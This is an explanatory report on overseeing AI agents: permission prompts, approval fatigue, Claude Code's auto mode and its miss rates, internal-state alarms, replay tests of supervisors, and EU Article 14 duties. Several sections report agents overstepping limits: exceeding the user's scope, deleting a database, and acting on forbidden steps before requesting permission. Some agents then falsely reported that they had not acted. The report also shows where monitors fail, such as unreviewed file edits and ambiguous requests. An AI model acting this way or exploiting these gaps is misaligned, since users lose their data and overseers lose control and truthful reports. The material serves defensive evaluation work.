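Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Connecting the facts may have helped further, but the study was too small to confirm this. After adjustment for differences such as task type, reviewers with the ledger approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful requests than those with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. A team with a bare prompt should therefore start by adding the arguments, the instruction and the history.

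The ledger didn't help when the harm depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either card, perhaps because one sentence is too short to explain a long chain.

Better cards also take more of the reviewer's time. The earlier calculation of how many agents one reviewer can cover uses the ledger's median of 33 seconds. A few very long decisions usually pull the average above the median, so real queues would probably be longer than in that example.

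More careful reviewers also refuse more harmless requests. Suppose only 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, rather than half. At the rates in the study, reviewers with the ledger would stop seven or eight of the ten, but would also refuse about 140 harmless requests. Reviewers with the bare prompt would stop four or five and refuse about 80 harmless requests. People would probably refuse fewer requests once they noticed that nearly all were harmless, and would then miss more of the harmful ones.

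The ledger's sentence comes from a monitor, a program that records each call and tracks which data went into each file, so the sentence is only as reliable as the monitor. In a separate test without reviewers, the monitor caught 107 of 120 violations. It caught 86% of those that built up over several steps, but only 64% when some of its records were missing.

The monitor can also block calls by itself. For one agent, this cut runs with a harmful effect from 52 of 120 to 6, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100. It makes sense to let a program decide whether a call breaks the user's rule when it can. The reviewer can then concentrate on calls for which the monitor lacks evidence, using a card that shows what evidence is missing.

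### Approval fatigue

The volunteers judged only 12 requests each, and harmful ones came up often enough to keep them alert. A developer using a coding agent may see hundreds of requests in a session, nearly all of them harmless.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The company suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because a perfectly attentive reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which is less likely to happen with a single command.

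Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them that it concerned permission prompts. Partway through each session, the software replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The share was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

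Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its block rate did not vary with session length. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode had allowed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic was testing its own product in a staged setting. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a bad command wouldn't have harmed them, and many developers would probably be more careful with their own files. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how much harmless work either reviewer would have blocked. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within a session, because the stakes were equally low at the start.

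The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. A model judged that 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. But users choose their own mode, and those who approve actions by hand may be doing riskier work.

Developers differ in how carefully they say they review permission requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents are probably less careful than they report, since people may not notice their own lapses.

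Fatigue can also lead people to stop requiring approval. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any Python program to run, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Similarly, in the file-damage reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, automatic approvals were more common than uninformative prompts.

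### Asking less often

Letting each approval cover similar actions can reduce the number of requests. An "always allow" button does this badly because it usually covers every later call to the same tool, as the "trust" option in Strands Agents does.

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a system that offers narrower choices. If an agent wants to search a sales folder for prices, the user can allow searches in the current file only or anywhere in that folder. Later searches within the chosen limit run without a prompt, but a search of the user's whole home directory triggers a new prompt. The user can also set absolute rules, such as never sending files from outside the project to other companies.

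On 984 recorded sequences of tool calls, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless calls through without asking and caught 99.4% of calls that went beyond what the user had allowed. On 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls. In a 16-person study, participants chose ConLeash's limited "always allow" options 3.5 times as often as the comparison system's tool-wide option. That could save many prompts, but the limits have to be right.

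People may not be good at setting limits before they see a request. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares three ways of supervising an agent over a simulated day. The 113 participants approved actions one at a time, relied on a model's review, or wrote their own rules in advance. Salerno and colleagues report that the rules blocked fewer overreaching actions than either alternative. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and people approved most of the overreaching actions while the agent was running. ConLeash lets people set a limit when they see a real request, which may be easier.

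### How an automated check decides

Auto mode removes most prompts by having a second model review the agent's actions. By 12 November 2026, it was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the software handles each call:

1. If the tool can only read, or the user has allowed the command in advance, the call runs without review. Auto mode ignores advance permissions that are broad enough to let the agent run any program.
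2. If the call edits a file inside the project, it also runs without review, because developers can usually inspect and reverse such edits with version control.
3. Anything else, such as a shell command or web request, goes to the reviewing model. The model first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it would block the call, it takes a second look and reasons through the case before deciding.

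The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the reviewer's decision, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it. A separate program scans the results for such instructions and warns the agent if it finds any.

This design leaves the reviewing model short of context. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the reviewing model can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. By August 2026, the company had supplied some of the missing context from facts that don't depend on the agent's account. For example, the company now tells the model whether a code repository is public before the agent sends anything to it, and whether a reset would discard unsaved changes.

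A blocked agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it stops.

The company has published error rates for several tests:

| Version | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | 10,000 real calls from its employees' sessions | Blocked 0.4% of harmless calls |
| Spring 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
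| Spring 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| Summer 2026 | 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study | Missed 11% |
| Summer 2026 | Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Missed 12% before improvements and 7% after |

The tests differ too much to show a trend from spring to summer. The 17% is also imprecise, because with only 52 actions the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

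The model's second check cut the share of harmless calls blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of overreaching actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. A team could instead send every call that fails the quick first check to a person. That person would see 85 of every 1,000 harmless calls, which could bring back the fatigue that auto mode is meant to avoid.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't clearly agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code.

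### Why an independent test found an 81% miss rate

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the spring version for this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or acceptable risk was not. While working on these requests, the agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers judged each one against a reference answer. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked.

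Part of the difference from the company's 17% arises because 93 of the 253 actions were edits to files inside the project, which the reviewing model never saw. Such an edit can do the same damage as a command. When the usual command-line tool was missing, agents often edited the files that record a system's state instead. On clean-up tasks, where this was most common, auto mode missed 92.9% of harmful actions.

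The rest of the difference comes from the ambiguous requests. Among the 160 actions that the model did review, it blocked 29.7% of the harmful ones (a 70.3% miss rate) and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so its decisions on these requests were no better than chance. Ji and colleagues don't regard their result as contradicting the company's figures, because they deliberately chose a different kind of work.

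Auto mode therefore seems good at stopping plainly dangerous commands but poor at working out what a vague request permits. Users can help by stating the scope. If they write "Delete my local branches that are already merged" instead of "clean up old branches", the reviewing model can compare a command with the stated scope.

Clearer requests don't ensure that every action is checked. *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026) notes that file operations Claude Code already allows inside the working directory still skip the check. A team that keeps important configuration files in a project should protect them separately.

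Another test, by the company Trajectory Labs, provides little evidence of how well auto mode stops prompt injections. None of 720 injections succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with permission checks switched off, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The tester study suggests that this works only if requests to review these changes are rare and look different from routine ones.

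### Watching instead of approving

Some experienced users have largely stopped approving individual actions and instead interrupt the agent when something looks wrong. In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over roughly the same range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%, where a turn is the stretch from when the agent starts work to when it next stops.

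The company concludes that experienced users still oversee agents but do it differently. It argues that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that what matters is whether people can intervene when they need to. The tester study, published six months later, supports the first part of this argument, because having to approve every action made people worse at spotting the dangerous one.

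However, more interruptions don't necessarily mean that users prevent more harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The study doesn't report how many harmful actions users stopped, or how many they missed while watching.

Watching also takes time that an overseer may not have. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which someone could follow. But the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes in late September. Few people would watch closely for that long. Damage may also happen too quickly for a watcher to stop it, as when an agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. Watching is therefore best suited to work that can be reversed, such as most coding, and irreversible actions still need a gate.

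Many developers both watch agents work and check the results later. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, and 52.3% said they check the result afterwards.

### Reviewers who are confident and wrong

A later check helps only if people can tell good work from bad. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic tests didn't catch. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

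Participants fixed the hidden mistake in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high when they missed the mistake as when they fixed it.

Time spent was a better sign of whether participants would fix the mistake. They took 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed it and 5.8 when they didn't, though the repair itself may account for part of the difference. Participants who were advanced in the programming language fixed 57% of the mistakes, while beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference, so a team shouldn't assume that the people who use agents most are its best reviewers.

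A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed the hidden mistake in 12 of 24 cases when its task came right after one in which the tests had failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

A clearer display can even increase overconfidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record of steps in Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. The new version listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the evidence.

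Twelve employees of a large technology company used both versions to judge whether the agent's answers were right. When they correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new version and 271 with the old. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new version and 73% with the old, a difference too small to mean much. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new version and 3.6 with the old.

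The researchers suspect that the green check marks contributed to this. The marks were based on the agent's reasoning, so if that reasoning wrongly treated a requirement as met, the display showed a check mark. The Cumulative Consent Ledger avoids this problem by taking its facts from recorded events and giving no verdict. In that study, reviewers' confidence matched their accuracy better with the ledger than with the other cards, but nobody tested what happens when the ledger's sentence is wrong.

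Both studies concern finished work, and reviewers may behave differently when they must decide before an action runs. Even so, a team shouldn't treat a reviewer's confidence as evidence that the review worked. It can learn more by planting requests it knows are harmful and counting how many the reviewer approves.

### Reviewers that learn when to interrupt

Auto mode checks for dangerous actions, but a reviewer could also interrupt when an agent is about to waste effort. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, trained small models, called HiSentinel, to do this for coding agents. Before each action, HiSentinel either allows it, sends the agent back with a suggestion, or pauses to ask a person for missing information or permission.

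Actions are hard to judge in advance because the best evidence about them is what happens afterwards. The researchers therefore collected 6,923 moments from recordings of past runs, each just before an agent acted. GPT-5.5 labelled each moment with the best response, using the record of what happened next. People then checked the interventions it proposed and rejected a quarter of them.

A larger "teacher" model learned to judge these moments with the rest of the recording in view. HiSentinel, the "student", saw only what was available before the action. Its training reduced this loss:

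loss = error on the labels + λ × m × difference from the teacher's judgement

λ sets how much weight the teacher gets. The switch m is 1 if the teacher was right and seeing the outcome made it more confident in the right answer. Otherwise m is 0, and the student learns from the label alone.

With the larger version of HiSentinel, a Qwen3-Coder agent solved 22 of 50 software tasks instead of 15. On 100 tasks with important details removed, it solved 33 instead of 23. A stronger agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gained less. It solved 33 of the 50 tasks instead of 30, and 61 of the 100 instead of 58.

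HiSentinel interrupted the Qwen3-Coder agent 242 times on the 50 tasks, or about five times per task. The researchers judged 109 of these interruptions helpful, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. With HiSentinel, the agent completed eight tasks it had failed on its own and failed one it had completed. Another method, which comments on the agent's work every five steps, interrupted 284 times, but only three of its comments helped. With that method, the agent completed one task it had failed on its own and failed six it had completed.

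Missed interventions mattered more than unnecessary ones. Two versions of HiSentinel with simpler training raised fewer false alarms but missed more mistakes, and the agent solved only 17 or 18 tasks with them. An agent can often ignore a bad suggestion, but a missed mistake ends up in its work. False alarms would matter more if every interruption went to a tired person.

Zhao and colleagues trained HiSentinel to help agents finish tasks, not to prevent harm. An action that completes the task by exceeding the agent's authority could look like progress, so a team would still need to check separately whether the action is permitted.

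### Warnings from inside the model

All of these reviewers judge what an agent writes or does. A program with access to the model could also read the numbers the model computes internally, which might reveal a bad action before the agent writes a plan.

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, tested this on four models whose internal workings are open to researchers. They built pairs of tasks that differed in one fact, such as a line in a policy, so that the same action was allowed in one version and forbidden in the other. The program turns the model's internal numbers h into a warning score:

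score = w · h + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that forbidden actions score higher than other actions, including the same action when it is allowed. The program therefore has to detect more than the type of action. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 10% of the allowed actions in the training tasks scored above it.

Accuracy here means the chance that a run with a violation gets a higher score than one without, so guessing would give 0.50. Just after the agent had read the decisive fact, and before it had written a plan, accuracy was 0.58. This was slightly better than programs that read the agent's text, but far too low to justify stopping an agent. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* found that a model's preferred action switches several times before it settles, which may explain the low accuracy.

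Just before the tool call, accuracy rose to 0.94. The alarm caught 84–98% of violations, depending on the model, and went off for 7–14% of allowed actions. By then the agent had written its plan, and programs that read the text did as well or slightly better. But the internal reading takes almost no computation. When the researchers had pressured the agent to keep permissions out of its written reasoning, the internal reading was also better at predicting whether the agent would later misreport a violation.

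The researchers then used the alarm to trigger interventions. At the first alarm, the software adjusts the model's internal state and has it write that step again. At any later alarm, it holds the action and asks an approver. The test runs started from points where the agent had previously broken the rules. With Gemma-4, the interventions cut the share of runs with violations from 70% to 9%, and the agent still completed all of the allowed work. When another model acted as approver and passed unclear cases to a person, the person saw only a quarter of the requests.

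The tests used simulated tools. A team that rents a model over the internet usually can't read its internal state, so most teams would have to get this kind of alarm from the model's provider.

The study also found that agents sometimes carried out a forbidden action and then asked for permission as if it were still pending. If the approver refused, the agent could report that it had not been able to act, although the action had already succeeded. Among 1,081 violations in which the agent had seen the decisive fact, its final report was false 70% of the time after such a request and 8% of the time otherwise. An approver can't tell from the wording of the request that the action has already happened, so the harness should reject any request for permission that doesn't match a call it is still holding.

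## Testing an oversight arrangement before relying on it

A team can find out how well its oversight works by planting harmful actions and following what happens to them. The test has six steps:

1. **Plant** known harmful actions among ordinary ones.
2. **Count the catches:** how many planted actions the overseer tries to stop.
3. **Count the false alarms:** how many harmless actions the overseer tries to stop.
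4. **Record the time left** when each stop takes effect.
5. **Compare** every action that ran with its preview.
6. **Confirm** that each stop prevented the effect.

The team should test the arrangement on a copy of its systems, where a planted action that gets through can run. In a live system, the harness has to discard planted actions even if the overseer approves them, so a live test can't show whether a stop works.

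### Choosing what to plant

In a study of 1,053 testers, Anthropic planted one clearly dangerous command in each session. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a test that inserted failures of different severity into real coding sessions. Varying the severity is more useful to a team because it shows the level at which overseers begin to miss failures.

The team has to agree beforehand on what counts as harmful. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, who each labelled the same 125 actions by coding agents. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe and the cautious one only 45. An action is a poor test item if the team's own experts disagree this much about it.

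A planted action also mustn't be recognizable as planted. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for programs that audit agents, sets conditions for planted faults. For example, the fault has to match a documented kind of failure, no simple trick may reveal it, and people have to confirm that it is real. Neither of the benchmark's own two sets of planted faults met all the conditions. In one set, the editing left a mark that a simple rule could find every time. Similarly, if a team sent all its planted emails to one invented company, reviewers who noticed the name could catch every planted email without judging any of them.

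The harmful actions planted in a test should be rare, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. A test in which half the actions are harmful will therefore make overseers look better at catching harmful actions than they are.

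But planting errors also changes how people search. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the images. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in extra images with known answers and gave feedback on them. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the extra images. Reviewers who see many planted emails with wrong recipients may therefore get better at spotting wrong recipients but not wrong amounts.

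A team should vary the test actions it plants and keep planting them after the test, since detection may drop again if it stops. Airports already do this with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. However, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) point out in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that some of the pictures look unrealistic.

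### What to measure

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Catch rate | planted actions the overseer tried to stop / all planted actions |
| False-alarm rate | harmless actions the overseer tried to stop / all harmless actions |
| Time left | last moment when a stop would prevent the harm − moment the stop took effect |
| Match rate | actions that ran exactly as shown / all actions that ran |
| Stop success | timely stops that prevented the effect / all timely stops |
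| Prevention rate | planted actions whose effect a stop prevented / all planted actions |

The catch rate has to count planted actions that never reached a reviewer as misses. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) argues for measuring detection from end to end, including gaps in coverage and mistakes by human reviewers. Suppose a program monitors 95% of an agent's actions and flags 90% of the harmful ones it monitors, and a person then refuses 80% of those flagged. The catch rate is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 68%, well below the program's 90% flag rate. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) also counts a harmful action as missed if the reviewing model returns an error instead of an answer.

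Stricter reviewers raise more false alarms, so a team comparing two automated reviewers should set both to the same false-alarm rate. CatchBench uses 5% in one of its tests. Combining misses and false alarms into one figure can hide a large assumption about how much worse one is than the other. Turan counted letting through the most dangerous actions as 50 times worse than a false alarm, and with that weighting, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to send almost everything to a person.

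**Time left** is negative when a stop comes too late, and the team should report how many stops were late. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, measures a monitor's warning time to the point at which an error becomes unrecoverable. That is the right end point, because an agent may be able to recover from an error long after making it. In one run, the agent made the decisive error at step 4, but nothing exposed it until a check at step 14.

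In the match rate, an action that ran without a preview counts as a mismatch. This is stricter than most plan-adherence scores, which allow extra actions.

The team should confirm that a stop worked by checking the affected system, such as the mail server or the payment record, because the agent's own report may be false. The team should also check whether the agent reached the same result by another route.

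### A sample scorecard

In a hypothetical test, a shop's support agent proposes 1,000 actions, 40 of them planted, and each action runs after 60 seconds unless the reviewer vetoes it.

| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 30 of 40 | 75% |
| False-alarm rate | 48 of 960 | 5% |
| Time left | 27 of 30 stops in time | Median 22 s, worst 9 s late |
| Match rate | 917 of 926 | 99% |
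| Stop success | 26 of 27 | 96% |
| Prevention rate | 26 of 40 | 65% |

The reviewer recognised 30 of the 40 harmful actions, but three stops came too late and one didn't work, so 14 actions caused damage. A 70-second window would have been long enough for the three late stops. It probably wouldn't help with the ten actions the reviewer approved or overlooked, which may require a better card or fewer requests. Someone should also check each of the nine mismatches, because some, such as a changed recipient, are more serious than a changed comma.

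Forty planted actions give only a rough estimate, and the true prevention rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 78%. Even if the arrangement had stopped all 40, its true failure rate could be as high as 7%. To show that the failure rate is below 1%, a team would need about 300 planted actions with no failures.

### Measuring whether an intervention helps

Stopping a harmful action doesn't complete the agent's task. If an overseer replaces a wrong refund with another wrong refund, the customer is no better off. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measures whether an intervention leads to the right final result.

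The agents work in a simulated back office of an online shop, where they compensate customers for late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. The tasks contain traps, such as an outdated policy or two customers with the same name. At the end, a program compares the shop's records with the correct ones, down to the cent.

The test of an intervention has four steps:

1. **Restore.** The software repeats the recorded actions from the start up to the chosen step, and checks that every result is identical to the original.
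2. **Replace.** It runs one new action in place of the agent's own and shows the agent the result.
3. **Continue.** The same agent finishes the task without further help. The software repeats this five times, because the agent may act differently each time.
4. **Run the placebo.** The software restores the same point, runs the agent's original action and lets the agent continue, again five times.

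The score, in percentage points, is:

score = 100 × (successes with the new action / 5 − successes with the original action / 5)

The placebo is necessary because an agent that failed once may succeed on a second try. When the researchers restarted failed runs at a random step and kept the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without a placebo, a useless intervention could get credit for those successes. After subtracting the placebo, the score for these restarts was −0.6, or practically zero.

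The placebo can also reveal harm. In one run, the agent worked out a customer's compensation but failed to send a complete email about it. Different models proposed these changes after seeing the whole run:

| Change | Successes with the change | Successes with the placebo | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a different email at step 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Look up an order at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
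| Change a refund at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The changed refund ruined a run that the agent would probably have fixed by itself. Without the placebo, the change would score zero and look useless rather than harmful.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) notes that an earlier method, REFLECT, also used placebos, but that its developers didn't report how faithfully their replays reproduced the original runs.

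An alternative to replay is to ask people which step caused a failure and score models on whether they pick the same step. Canale and Soulis cite research showing that always naming the last step is right 67–96% of the time on several benchmarks of this kind. This shortcut lowers the score under replay. When the researchers made GPT-6.1 Sol always change the last step, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1.

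### Five models as live supervisors

For the live test, the researchers used 62 failed runs and 25 successful ones, keeping only runs with a stable outcome. A failed run counted as stable if replaying the agent's own action at the first checkpoint led to success at most one time in five.

The supervisor had to approve or replace every irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, and the agent's declaration that the task was complete. An average run had 17 of these checkpoints, the figure used earlier to work out how many agents one reviewer can cover. At each checkpoint, the supervisor saw the run so far and the pending action. It could intervene only once per run and didn't know whether the run would fail.

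The net score for a run is the effect of the intervention minus five points for the interruption, or zero if the supervisor never intervened.

| Supervisor | Failing runs with an intervention | Effect on failing runs | False alarms | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 | 2 of 25 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 | 3 of 25 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 | +21.7 |
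| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 | 8 of 25 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 | 3 of 25 | +18.1 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest net score, with a 95% interval from +21 to +38, but the test couldn't distinguish it from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download. All five supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run, so they would have scored almost equally on catch rate alone. They differed in whether they chose the right moment and the right replacement. Even the best supervisor achieved less than half of the possible improvement in success rate.

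False alarms did little harm, because the supervisor usually issued a refund or sent an email itself and the agent still completed the task. They would matter more in practice, where most runs succeed. If only 5% of runs were heading for failure, and the effects and false-alarm rates stayed the same, Gemini 3.8 Flash would score about +2.4 and GPT-6 Luna about +0.6.

### Explaining a failure and preventing it

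Four of the supervisors also diagnosed the same 62 failures afterwards, when they could see the whole run and knew that it had failed.

| Model | After the fact | Live | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | −14.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | −4.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | −1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | +3.2 |

Only the gap for GPT-6.1 Sol is too large to attribute to chance, with a 95% interval from 5 to 23 points. The model was among the better ones at explaining failures but the weakest at preventing them.

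The model's live interventions tended to come early. In 40% of the runs, it intervened before the point it later identified as the one to change. 81% of its interventions made the agent read something, such as a policy or an order, compared with 41–48% for the other supervisors. An agent that reads the right policy can still calculate the wrong refund 20 steps later, and by then the supervisor has used its only intervention. Once a run was over, the model could place its correction exactly where the mistake occurred.

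This suggests that judging a pending action takes a separate skill. The supervisor has to decide whether to act now or wait for a better moment, without knowing how the run will end. A team shouldn't choose a live supervisor by how well it explains old failures. But three of the four models showed no clear gap, and GPT-6.1 Sol might do better if it could intervene more than once.

### Limits of the replay test

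The agents in ReplayRCA made mistakes but didn't try to deceive their supervisors, so the scores don't measure how well these models would catch an agent that did.

All the runs come from one simulated office, and all the failures come from small models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 41 of the 62 failing runs, so when it supervised, it was mostly correcting runs by the same model. In 210 attempts, the researchers found no failures from a stronger agent that were stable enough to use.

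With only 25 successful runs, the false-alarm rates are imprecise. Gemini 3.8 Flash raised two false alarms, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 26%. Also, 18 of the 25 runs came from an agent that produced none of the failures, so a supervisor could in theory have recognised that agent's style and let its runs continue. The false alarms show no sign of this, since supervisors interrupted that agent's successful runs more often than those of the other agents.

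### Adding a deadline

The simulated office pauses while the supervisor thinks, so a slow supervisor is not at a disadvantage. The two best supervisors also wrote the most at each checkpoint, an average of 5,906 tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8,660 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, compared with 1,008 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports that the model writes about 300 tokens a second, so an average answer takes 20 seconds. An average answer from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash takes roughly 71 seconds, an estimate based on the 122.7 tokens a second that *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports for the model's predecessor. If GPT-6.1 Sol writes 100 tokens a second, which is only an assumption, its average answer takes ten seconds.

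Suppose the agent proceeds by itself when the deadline passes. A late intervention then has no effect but still costs five points for the interruption:

net score = average effect × share of interventions in time − average interruption cost

The table assumes that every answer takes the model's average time.

| Supervisor | No deadline | 30 seconds | 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +29.1 | +29.1 | −3.5 |
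| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +27.5 | −3.7 | −3.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +18.1 | +18.1 | +18.1 |

With a 15-second deadline, the weakest supervisor becomes the best. The change would be less abrupt in practice because answer times vary. If half of Gemini 3.8 Flash's interventions arrived in time, and they were as useful as the late ones, its net score would be +12.8. A team should therefore record how long each answer takes and apply its own deadline to the results.

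If the agent waits for each answer instead, the supervisor keeps its full score, but 17 checkpoints at 20 seconds each add more than five and a half minutes to a run.

Shorter reasoning doesn't always worsen a model's judgement. In the after-the-fact test, GPT-6.1 Sol scored +40.6 with an average of 283 tokens of reasoning and +45.2 with 3,385, a difference that could be due to chance. But Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 15.2 points from much longer reasoning. A team with a tight deadline should test each model at a reasoning setting that fits the deadline.

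### What EU law will require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require AI systems classed as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to allow effective human oversight. A shop's refund agent would probably not be classed as high-risk.

The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people can effectively oversee such a system while it is in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it. As far as appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

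- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too readily
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The article doesn't require a preview or approval of each action, and it sets no maximum time for a stop to take effect. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, it requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement.

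These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates its entry into force to 27 July 2026. The new dates depend on the kind of system:

| System | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
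| High-risk AI in products listed in Section A of Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery, including many robots | Through separate machinery rules, which must apply by 2 August 2028 |

A system put on the market before the duties start to apply to it is subject to them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the system is intended for public authorities, its provider and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply.
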